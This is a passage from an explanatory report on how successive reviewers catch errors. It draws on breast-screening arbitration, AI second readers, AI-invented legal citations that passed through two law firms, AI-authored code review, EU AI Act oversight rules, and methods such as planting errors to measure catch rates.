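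The second system might also share the first one's blind spots, since the errors of Kohli's language models were correlated even though the models came from several developers. So although an AI checker reads differently from the lawyer, it may read much like the AI that wrote the memo.

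## Who should decide when reviewers disagree?

Each extra reader, human or AI, flags some cases that the others don't, and somebody has to decide which flags to act on. In breast screening, the arbiter or panel who decides can dismiss real cancers along with the false alarms. Yee reports that of the 33 English centres in the large count described earlier, 11 gave disputed cases to a single third reader and 22 settled them by consensus.

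### How many cancers do arbiters dismiss?

A screening service usually can't tell whether an arbiter was right to clear a woman, because women who are cleared have no further tests. In two Italian screening programmes, an expert third reader judged 298 cases on which two readers had disagreed, but all the women had further tests whatever the expert decided. The expert would have cleared 216 of them, which would have cut the programmes' recalls by 41%. One of those 216 women had cancer, compared with five of the 82 whom the expert wanted to recall.

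*Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) describes a panel of three radiologists who reviewed 183 cases that two readers still disagreed about after discussing them. One vote was enough to refer a woman for tests. The panel referred 89 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Among the 94 it did not refer, the next screen two years later found three cancers, each at the spot the first readers had disagreed about. Even with this lenient rule, then, the panel missed at least three of 23 cancers. It also did little to reduce referrals, since referring all 183 women would have raised the referral rate at repeat screens only from 0.8% to 0.9%.

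Arbitration did more harm in the later Dutch exercise described above, where it cut the sensitivity of blinded reading by about seven percentage points. The service would have missed one cancer for roughly every 17 women it spared a recall. Danish arbitrators did better at catching cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that they recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer whose cases went to arbitration and cleared 52.5% of those without cancer.

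The largest count comes from Norway, where *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women for two years. In consensus meetings, readers dismissed 27,008 of about 35,800 disputed cases. The women they recalled had 697 cancers, and another 340 appeared among the women they dismissed, 97 of them between screens. The readers therefore recalled about two thirds of the women with disputed screens who had cancer or soon would.

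That measure is harsh, because some of the 340 cancers grew after the screen and some were in a different place from the disputed spot, or in the other breast. But a dismissed case was riskier than one that nobody had flagged. Interval cancers followed 3.9 of every thousand dismissals, compared with 1.7 of every thousand screens that both readers had passed. The dismissals include cases that both readers had flagged. (An earlier Norwegian analysis, *Screening-detected breast cancers*, gives 2.9 per thousand after dismissal.) The cancers that followed a dismissal were similar in size and spread to those that followed two clear readings. Their median size was 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes.

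### What happened to the AI's extra cancers

In the previous section's simulations, an AI reader could help catch many cancers that a second human misses, provided that arbiters act on its flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether real arbiters do. They compared two ways of reading past mammograms from two London centres, covering 45,602 women after exclusions. One used the verdicts of the two original human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's verdict with that of Google's AI system. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's own rules.

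The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found between screens or at the next one. The counts below come from their percentages. "Before" means at least one of the two readers had flagged the woman.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
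| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the human and the AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the two humans. Arbitration reduced that lead to nine, a difference that could easily be chance. It also cut detection of interval cancers in the AI arm from 32.4% to 8.8%, removing most of the hoped-for benefit of finding cancers years earlier. Replacing the second reader with AI still saved an estimated 36% to 44% of reading time without a measurable loss of accuracy, which may be reason enough to do it.

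The panels dismissed most early signs of cancer, whoever had flagged them. In the human arm, they dismissed 30 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that a reader had flagged (59%), compared with 75% in the AI arm. They also dismissed 26 cancers in the human arm that the real service had recalled and diagnosed at the time, so two panels can reach different decisions on the same images.

### Was it reasonable to overrule the AI?

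The panels overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for the system's developer in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe these as cases that panels "mistakenly overruled" and call for work on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results. The panels were wrong in hindsight, but they may not have made a mistake given what they could see at the time.

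The panels also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so they were right in 96% of the roughly 2,400 cases where they rejected its advice. Recalling all the women in those cases would have meant about 26 recalls for each cancer, compared with about five among the women the service did recall. No screening programme would accept about 26 recalls per cancer, so the panels could only have done better by telling the 93 women with cancer apart from the rest.

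The AI often gave the panels little help. It draws boxes around suspicious areas, and Warren and colleagues could compare the boxes with the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had not marked the right place. A panel that sees healthy tissue in a box and clears the woman has judged the marked area correctly, even though she has a cancer somewhere else. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also harmless areas, and in four it had marked one cancer and missed another. In the remaining 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, so these are the cases most likely to be real mistakes by the panels.

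Even in those 24, there may have been little to see. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists who knew cancer had followed still found no abnormality on 69% of 119 earlier mammograms from women with interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional images, the figure was 41% of 46 cancers. Another system besides Google's also misplaced its marks. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined ten missed cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The software gave all ten at least an intermediate score but marked the wrong region in seven.

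The panels could also look at images from the previous screen, which the AI does not use. Earlier images existed for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so the panels may have followed a good rule in cases where it failed.

The AI also scored each box, but the software showed the panels only the boxes, so one that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one that the system rated very suspicious. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and after the study 15 of the 21 who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. That level of trust seems about right given how often the boxes were wrong. Showing the scores would probably help more than asking readers to trust every box equally.

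### Do panels distrust flags from an AI?

The strongest evidence of distrust comes from a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Every case that any of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report the outcome of these discussions for each combination of flags.

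| Who flagged the case | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Panels recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, although cancer was far more common among the women recalled after an AI flag. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports invasive cancer in 13% of women recalled after an AI flag and about 3% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The panels' reluctance to act on AI flags is the reverse of what happened in the previous section's experiments,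 where readers accepted too much of the AI's advice.

But a high yield doesn't prove that the panels set too high a bar. If a few of the AI's flags pointed to fairly obvious cancers and the rest to specks that looked harmless, a panel with one fair standard for everyone would recall only a few of these women and find cancer in many of those it recalled. We would need to know how many of the 1,800 women sent home after an AI-only flag had cancer, and the researchers had not followed them for long enough to find out. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' other explanation, that the signs only the AI flags may be "less obvious for a radiologist". This is quite likely, since two radiologists had already looked at each of these mammograms and passed it.

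Other screening services help test the idea. According to figures from Lehnen and colleagues, German panels recalled women flagged only by AI nearly four times as often as Swedish panels did. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Scotland. The service made its normal decision before seeing the AI's result. If the AI flagged for recall a woman whom the service had cleared, human arbiters looked at her images again.

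| AI-only flags | Reviewed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (Dembrower and colleagues) | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Scotland (de Vries and colleagues) | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Germany (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

The Germans recalled many more women than the Swedish panels did but found about the same number of cancers per flag. If the Swedish panels had dismissed many cancers that further tests would have found, the Germans should have found noticeably more. This suggests that panels which recall few AI-only flags may be picking roughly the right ones, but the evidence is weak because the three services used different software and thresholds, and 40 cancers is a small number.

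The panels' decisions in the middle rows of the Swedish table are harder to excuse. When two radiologists flagged a case and the AI didn't, panels recalled 360 women (57%), 351 of whom turned out not to have cancer. When the AI and only one radiologist flagged a case, panels recalled just 39%, though cancer was ten times as common among the women they recalled. Hard-to-see signs can't fully explain this, because at least one radiologist had flagged every case in both groups. Perhaps the panels counted human votes and gave the AI's vote less weight.

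German data also suggest that panels give too little weight to an AI's "normal" tag. In the AI group of Eisemann and colleagues' study, 8,032 cases that the software had tagged as normal still went to consensus. Panels recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Distrust of correct AI flags gets more attention, but panels may do more needless harm by siding with a colleague who flagged a case the AI tagged as normal.

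GEMINI also shows that it can be worth reopening a decision. Four of its 11 extra cancers were in women whom human arbiters had already cleared. The second look took a minute or less in nine out of ten cases. Each arbiter spent under two hours per extra cancer, compared with about eight hours of reading for a Dutch second reader. The arbiters' most common reason for not recalling a woman, in 54% of cases, was that her images showed no notable change from earlier ones. As in the Swedish trial, we don't yet know how many of the women they cleared had cancer, because the three-year follow-up isn't finished.

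### Comparing the rules

A majority vote could settle disagreements without a panel. In the Swedish trial, recalling every woman flagged by at least two of the three readers would have meant 1,745 recalls, about 30% more than the panels made. It would also have missed 28 of the 235 cancers that the panels found, though it might have found others among the women the panels did not recall. As the earlier arithmetic suggested, a majority vote does badly on cases that only one reader can see.

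Giving every reader an equal vote also ignores what the service knows about its readers. If the Swedish service had required the AI and at least one radiologist to agree before recalling a woman, it would have recalled 629 fewer women than under the majority rule and missed only nine more of the known cancers. But that rule lets the AI veto a recall, which is dangerous if a change in the X-ray machines makes the AI start missing cancers.

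Letting a senior person decide is simpler, and common. English services may use a skilled radiographer as the sole arbiter or as the leader of a panel, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). Both advantages it lists concern staffing, since services can work more flexibly and avoid a backlog when readers are short. A senior arbiter's verdict depends on that person's skill with difficult cases. Garnett's *Arbitration cancers* (2011) reports 5,635 arbitrations in Coventry, where a third reader settles disputes. These led to 1,519 recalls and 128 cancer diagnoses, so an arbiter there saw at most a few cancers in every hundred cases and could easily get used to deciding against recall.

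The rule for which cases go to arbitration affects how the first readers behave, whoever arbitrates. One of the two London centres arbitrated only disagreements, while the other also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged. Readers at the second centre flagged far more healthy women, presumably because they knew that someone would check every flag. Its panels handled almost three times as many cases in the human arm, yet the two centres had nearly identical sensitivity and specificity. Two centres can't settle the question, but a firm that sends every flag to a partner may get more flags without much gain in accuracy. Klompenhouwer and colleagues tested a rule under which a third reader sees only disputed findings of low suspicion, which seems a better use of a scarce expert's time.

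A panel could also judge each case without knowing who flagged it. If the software drew the same kind of box for a radiologist's mark as for the AI's, neither bias against the AI nor a wish to spare a colleague's feelings could affect the decision. Warren and colleagues could not do this because the AI's boxes were on the images and the human opinions were on paper. It would be worth testing whether blinded panels still recall few of the cases that only the AI flagged. If they did, the signs would be hard to see, and if they recalled many more, the problem would be distrust.

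As a permanent rule, though, blinding discards useful evidence. In Sweden, cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist turned out to be cancer about seven times as often as cases flagged by two radiologists without the AI. A panel should have this information, but it would probably do best to judge the images first, then see who flagged the case, how confident they were and how often such flags have proved right.

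All these rules end in a yes or a no, but judging by the Norwegian figures, a final "no" seems wrong for some disputed cases. Martiniussen and colleagues propose inviting the dismissed women back after one year instead of two. The 27,008 disputed dismissals in their study were followed by 340 cancers, or one for every 79 women, while routine screening found one for every 161. Many of the 340 would have been found at the next routine screen anyway, so the main benefit would be for the 97 women whose cancers appeared between screens, if those cancers were visible by the earlier screen. The researchers warn that the extra screens would also bring more false alarms and more work. Warren and colleagues mention similar options for women the AI flags, including earlier follow-up and additional imaging. They also mention recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident.

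A law firm can do something similar with less work. Suppose a junior lawyer thinks a recent judgment defeats the argument in an AI-drafted memo, and a senior lawyer disagrees. The senior lawyer can leave the judgment out of the memo, or can include a sentence saying that it might apply and what it would change. If the sentence is included, the client learns about the risk even if the senior lawyer was wrong to dismiss it. A memo with twenty such sentences would be of little use, so somebody still has to decide which doubts are serious enough to include.

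## What is known about people checking AI-written text, code and decisions in turn?

Firms already have several people check AI-written work one after another, but researchers have hardly studied the practice. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had two people check the same AI outputs and counted what only the second one found, as the Dutch screening studies did with mammograms. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on who answers for harm that language models cause. They found that researchers call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule, and argue for most safeguards without measuring them. Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

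The direct evidence comes mainly from two studies in which several people reviewed the same AI output, a court case with unusually complete records, and figures on how programmers review each other's code.

### When two people review the same AI output

*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents work as colleagues in an organisation. An AI judge grades the agents' work, and the researchers checked the judge by having people grade the same work. Two people separately graded 157 runs and reached the same overall verdict on 73.9% of them.

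The reviewers passed 47.5% of runs, so when one passed a run, the other failed it about 27% of the time. In English screening, blinded second readers recalled about 1.7% of the women the first reader had cleared. Much of that difference arises because the reviewers thought about half of the agents' runs were bad, whereas under 1% of the women had cancer. A second reviewer of agents' runs would raise many objections, but we don't know how many would be right. Two equally good reviewers can disagree often, as the skin pathologists did.

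The AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 81.8% of the same runs, more often than the two people agreed with each other. That isn't enough reason for a firm to replace its second reviewer with the judge. A judge whose verdicts are close to the average opinion will agree with each person more often than two people with different quirks agree with each other, even if it's no more accurate than they are. It could also share the mistakes that most people make, which a second check is supposed to catch.

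*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows how strongly an AI's comments can affect the people who review after it. Five people reviewed 120 AI-generated video ads with AI judges' findings on screen, and most ads had three reviewers. Two people later reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden, one of whom had reviewed the same ads two weeks earlier. That person marked the product as wrong in 57% of the scenes with the findings on screen and 19% with them hidden.

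This is only one reviewer, and we can't tell which set of marks was better. The reviewer may have used the AI findings to catch real flaws they had missed alone, or may have accepted trivial complaints because the AI raised them. Either way, a firm gets much less from three people who have all seen the same AI findings than from three independent opinions. The AI's influence probably varied with the type of problem, since the reviewers found most of the problems in the ads' scripts on their own.

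### How false citations passed through two law firms

Lawyers who file false citations sometimes have to explain under oath how it happened. The court file in *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), an insurance dispute in California, contains a sanctions order and sworn statements from three lawyers, so we can trace the errors from person to person. The court had appointed a special master, a retired judge, to handle a disagreement over which documents the insurer could keep confidential.

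Ellis George and K&L Gates both represented the plaintiff. In April 2025, a senior lawyer at Ellis George who was preparing for another trial used three AI tools to help research an outline for a brief. The lawyer emailed the outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The associate wrote the brief from the outline and separate research, and the partner and the senior lawyer commented on it. Ellis George took charge of filing it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

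| Who | What they saw | What they assumed | What would have stopped the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyer, Ellis George | The AI research and the drafts | The notes were accurate, and someone had checked the citations before filing | Looking up the cases, or warning colleagues about the AI research |
| Associate, K&L Gates | The outline | Ellis George had already checked its citations | Looking up the outline's cases too |
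| Partner, K&L Gates | The outline and a draft | A trusted colleague's citations were right, and the final steps would include a check | Asking who was doing the check |
| Partner, after the special master's query | An email about two bad citations | The problem was probably limited to those two | Checking the other 25 |

The associate had looked up every case found in the separate research, but not the ones from the outline. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. The hospital nurses described earlier were also less likely to double-check colleagues they trusted.

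K&L Gates blocks its lawyers from using AI tools until they have had training. This policy applied only to its own lawyers, so it did not stop the false citations that another firm sent by email.

The special master noticed the first two errors and emailed the lawyers the same day. The lawyers removed those two citations and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. An auditor would call this a conclusion error, because two false citations from one source are a strong reason to suspect the others. When the special master then demanded a full explanation, the lawyers checked every citation and reported the errors within three days.

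These errors were easy to find once somebody looked. According to the special master, apparently nobody at either firm had checked the AI research before filing. The case is therefore little evidence of how many errors a second reader catches, because nobody gave these citations a second reading. It shows that several competent people can work on a document while each believes that someone else is responsible for a particular check.

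The special master might easily have missed the errors too. He found some of the cited cases persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that they did not exist. He wrote that he had almost included them in a judicial order. He struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay the other side $31,100.

A later reader sometimes catches such errors. The order mentions *United States v. Cohen*, a 2024 decision in which a defence lawyer had told the court that she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief. The colleague said he would have withdrawn them at once if given the chance.

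Like the audit enforcement cases, these court cases show how a review chain fails but not how often, because there is no court record when a second lawyer catches a false citation before filing.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Such conferences normally send each paper to several reviewers. We don't know how many papers with invented references the reviewers rejected, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this estimate. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so this may be another check that everyone leaves to someone else.

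### When the volume outgrows the reviewers

A review chain that works for ten memos a week may not work for thirty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it.

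The company roughly reached its target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
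| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% over the same period, their number rose roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approved silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at it. We would expect the steady three a month if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and dealt with the extra load quickly, but it isn't enough to show that they did. Many reviewers could also see that software had already reviewed the change, which may have reassured them, though the study did not test this.

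Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on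 whether AI wrote it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. On these pull requests, contributors who did not own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume keeps growing. Naito writes the constraint as

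V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If the load V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling C delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by only 2.6 years. After that, they must either skip outputs or spend less time on each. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who got less time per application after a promotion and then searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones on average.

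Naito's argument is about fields such as patents and court filings, where outsiders control how much material arrives. A company can decide how much AI-written code its developers submit, so it could reduce that amount when its reviewers can't keep up.

### What a steady revert rate means

Despite the drop in human review, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. One of their measures was how often developers undid a change after merging it. These reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the study than at the start.

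Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Revert counts therefore mostly reflect obvious failures that developers discover quickly. They leave out undiscovered security holes, code that will be hard to maintain, and mistakes that developers fix with another change.

The researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code. In the week or two after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But that comparison leaves out fixes by colleagues and problems that surface later.

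The number of failures can also grow while their share stays steady. If 2% of changes go badly wrong both before and after the volume triples, the company has three times as many bad changes. The share can even fall simply because the volume is growing. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, each two months after merging, while the number of changes grows by 10% a month. Reverts will then make up only about 1.7% of each month's pull requests, because they undo changes from two months earlier, when there were fewer.

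The result is still informative, because if human reviewers had been catching many serious, obvious bugs that software missed, reverts should have risen as human review declined. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught those bugs, or the human reviewers had never caught many of them. Either would be useful to know before a firm pays for a second human reviewer, though reverts don't measure subtle errors.

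### Does EU law require a blinded second check?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It doesn't set a number of reviewers for most of these systems, but Article 14(5) does for certain biometric identification systems, such as software that recognises faces from a distance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must be competent and trained for the task and have the authority to do it.

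According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the most important uses of biometric identification, so the rule could cover rather little.

It also doesn't apply yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable. The National Law Review gives the new date for this category of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027.

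The word "separately" could mean that neither person may see the other's verdict, or just that each must do their own check. Article 14(5) does not mention blinding. The Act's explanatory Recital 73 allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also states that the requirement should not create an unnecessary burden. So on a plain reading, a second person who has seen the first person's confirmation could probably still comply, as long as they actually check the match. A court or regulator might take a stricter view.

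The difference could matter a lot, because a second person who always copies the first catches none of the first person's mistakes. The law's wording seems to require more than copying, but a log with two names would look the same whether or not the second person copied the first.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment could show whether a second person is checking or just copying.

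Even if the two people were strictly blinded to each other's judgements, both would be exposed to automation bias, because both start from the match the system proposed. An organisation could reduce this bias by showing each person several similar faces without revealing which one the system had chosen, though the law does not appear to require it.

### Where the medical analogy weakens

A mammogram reader has a limited set of images and one main question, whether anything looks like cancer, but a memo can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed in advance. *Counting the Bandages* shows how much easier a closed task is. Its AI reviewer could verify every line of a draft with nine lookups, and it caught every planted error whenever it made all nine. A lawyer checking for a missing judgment has no fixed number of lookups that would guarantee finding it.

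Naito points out that a reviewer of AI-written text must also work out what kind of statement each passage contains. A factual claim has to be true, an inference only plausible, and a calculation correct. So two lawyers may disagree because they are applying different standards to the same sentence, whereas two radiologists are answering the same question.

Errors in fluent text are harder to notice because people tend to judge text as true when it's easy to read, and AI systems write fluently whether or not they are right. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported output into a polished document that shows no doubt. Reviewers can do this themselves. If a junior lawyer deletes "this point may be disputed" to make a memo read better, the senior lawyer loses a useful warning. Double reading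 of X-rays doesn't carry this risk, because the first radiologist doesn't edit the image that the second one reads.

However, some errors in text are much easier to confirm than a faint shadow on a mammogram. Anyone who searches a legal database for an invented case will soon find that it isn't there. The catch rates from screening may underestimate how often reviewers catch errors like this, provided someone does the search.

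A single catch rate can be misleading because a memo can contain such different errors. Suppose half of a firm's errors are false citations and half are missing judgments, and each reviewer catches 95% of the false citations but only 5% of the missing judgments. One reviewer then catches 50% of all errors. A second reviewer with the same strengths catches only about 10% of the rest, because nearly all of them are missing judgments. The firm could report an excellent record on citations while most of the dangerous errors got through. Cancers also vary in how hard they are to see, but screening services have at least measured how many each reader finds.

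The most serious difference may be that reviewers of AI-written text seldom learn which of their verdicts were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that repeated good experiences can make people trust an AI system more than it deserves, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. Two reviewers who never see their mistakes could both become less careful over the years, and each could take the other's steady approval as a sign that the work is fine.

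## How can an organisation measure whether its reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers can agree often and still miss most errors. Suppose two lawyers check the same 1,000 AI-drafted memos, 40 of which contain a serious error. If both are careless and each objects to about 20 memos more or less at random, they agree on 96% of the memos, but each catches only about 2% of the errors. Two careful lawyers who each catch 70% of the errors and wrongly object to 5% of the sound memos, independently of each other, agree on only 89%. A firm that rewards agreement will therefore favour carelessness as well as copying. The approval rate isn't a better guide, since 98% approval could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them.

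Agreement can also make outputs look better than they are. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight differently configured versions of one AI model sort questions to Britain's Prime Minister by topic. All eight chose the same topic for 908 of 1,199 questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of those. When Yorke excluded the questions on which the versions disagreed, the main version's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A firm would similarly overstate the quality of its memos if it checked only those its reviewers agreed about.

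To calculate a catch rate, an organisation has to know how many errors its reviewers missed. It can plant errors, have someone re-review what passed, wait to see which approved outputs go wrong, or estimate the number of misses from the overlap between the errors two reviewers catch.

### Planting errors

Every day, airport X-ray systems add stored images of threats to the pictures of some real bags and record whether screeners report them. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners would otherwise almost never find out how well they detect them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, many airports make screeners who report too few of these images retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners reported 88%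 of the added images.

That figure may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some of the threats in the images looked fake. A screener who learns to spot bad fakes can score well without getting better at finding real threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, including 65% of those with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an unlikely place for a terrorist to hide it.

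Hospitals can plant cases too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) and wrongly flagged 20% of the cancer-free cases. Both rates matter because a reader who flagged every case would catch every cancer.

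To test reviewers of memos, someone outside the review chain can plant one realistic error in a draft, record it and send the draft through review as usual. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, offers useful examples, such as altering a number so that it contradicts a table, strengthening "comparably" into a claim of superiority, and reversing a conclusion while leaving the supporting text alone. A law firm should also delete judgments that defeat the memo's argument, since its reviewers are probably worst at noticing omissions. The best planted errors are modelled on real ones that the firm discovered too late. Whoever records the planted errors has to remove them all before the memo reaches a client.

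Planting errors can reveal that a check which looks thorough is missing mistakes. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers had an AI system check data that people had copied from documents. After the researchers changed ten publication dates, the system confirmed nine of the wrong dates as correct. It also missed 40 cells that they had filled with data from the wrong row or column, and it gave page numbers to support its approval, so a log of its checks would have looked excellent.

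The main weakness is that the result depends on which errors the firm plants. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer found 35% of the planted errors about experiments in research papers but only 10% of those in reasoning. An average of the two would reflect the mix of planted errors more than the reviewer's ability. Small samples also make the result imprecise. If a lawyer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%.

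### Re-reviewing a random sample

A firm can look for real errors in outputs it has already approved instead of inventing errors. It picks some of these outputs at random, hides the earlier verdicts, and gives the outputs to a strong reviewer with plenty of time. It should mix in some drafts with known errors so that this reviewer doesn't assume everything is sound.

Suppose the firm's reviewers have found 70 errors and passed 2,000 memos. The re-reviewer reads 200 of those memos and finds three serious errors, which suggests about 30 in all 2,000. The reviewers would then have caught 70 of about 100 errors. With only three found, though, the 2,000 memos could plausibly contain anywhere from 10 to 86 missed errors, which puts the catch rate between 45% and 87%. Re-review therefore works best where errors are fairly common or a case takes little time to check.

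The re-reviewer also misses errors, probably including many that the first reviewers missed. If the re-reviewer finds only 42% of the errors the first reviewers missed, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the passed memos contain about 71 errors and the catch rate is 50%. The known errors in the pile give a rough idea of how large this correction should be.

Re-reviewing only the outputs that look risky can miss most major errors, even though errors are more common in those outputs. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked AI translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by how likely they were to be wrong. A panel of AI judges found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest translations it labelled, but the researchers estimated that 60% of all major errors were outside the riskiest fifth. A firm can sample risky memos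 more heavily, as long as it also draws some at random from the rest and weights the results to account for the uneven sampling.

The re-reviewer should not know whether a memo later caused trouble. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person re-reading the mammogram knows that cancer followed.

### Following up what passed

Screening services learn about cancers they missed from interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, but only because someone else records the diagnoses. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study from Stockholm, linked mammograms to a regional cancer register and counted every diagnosis within two years.

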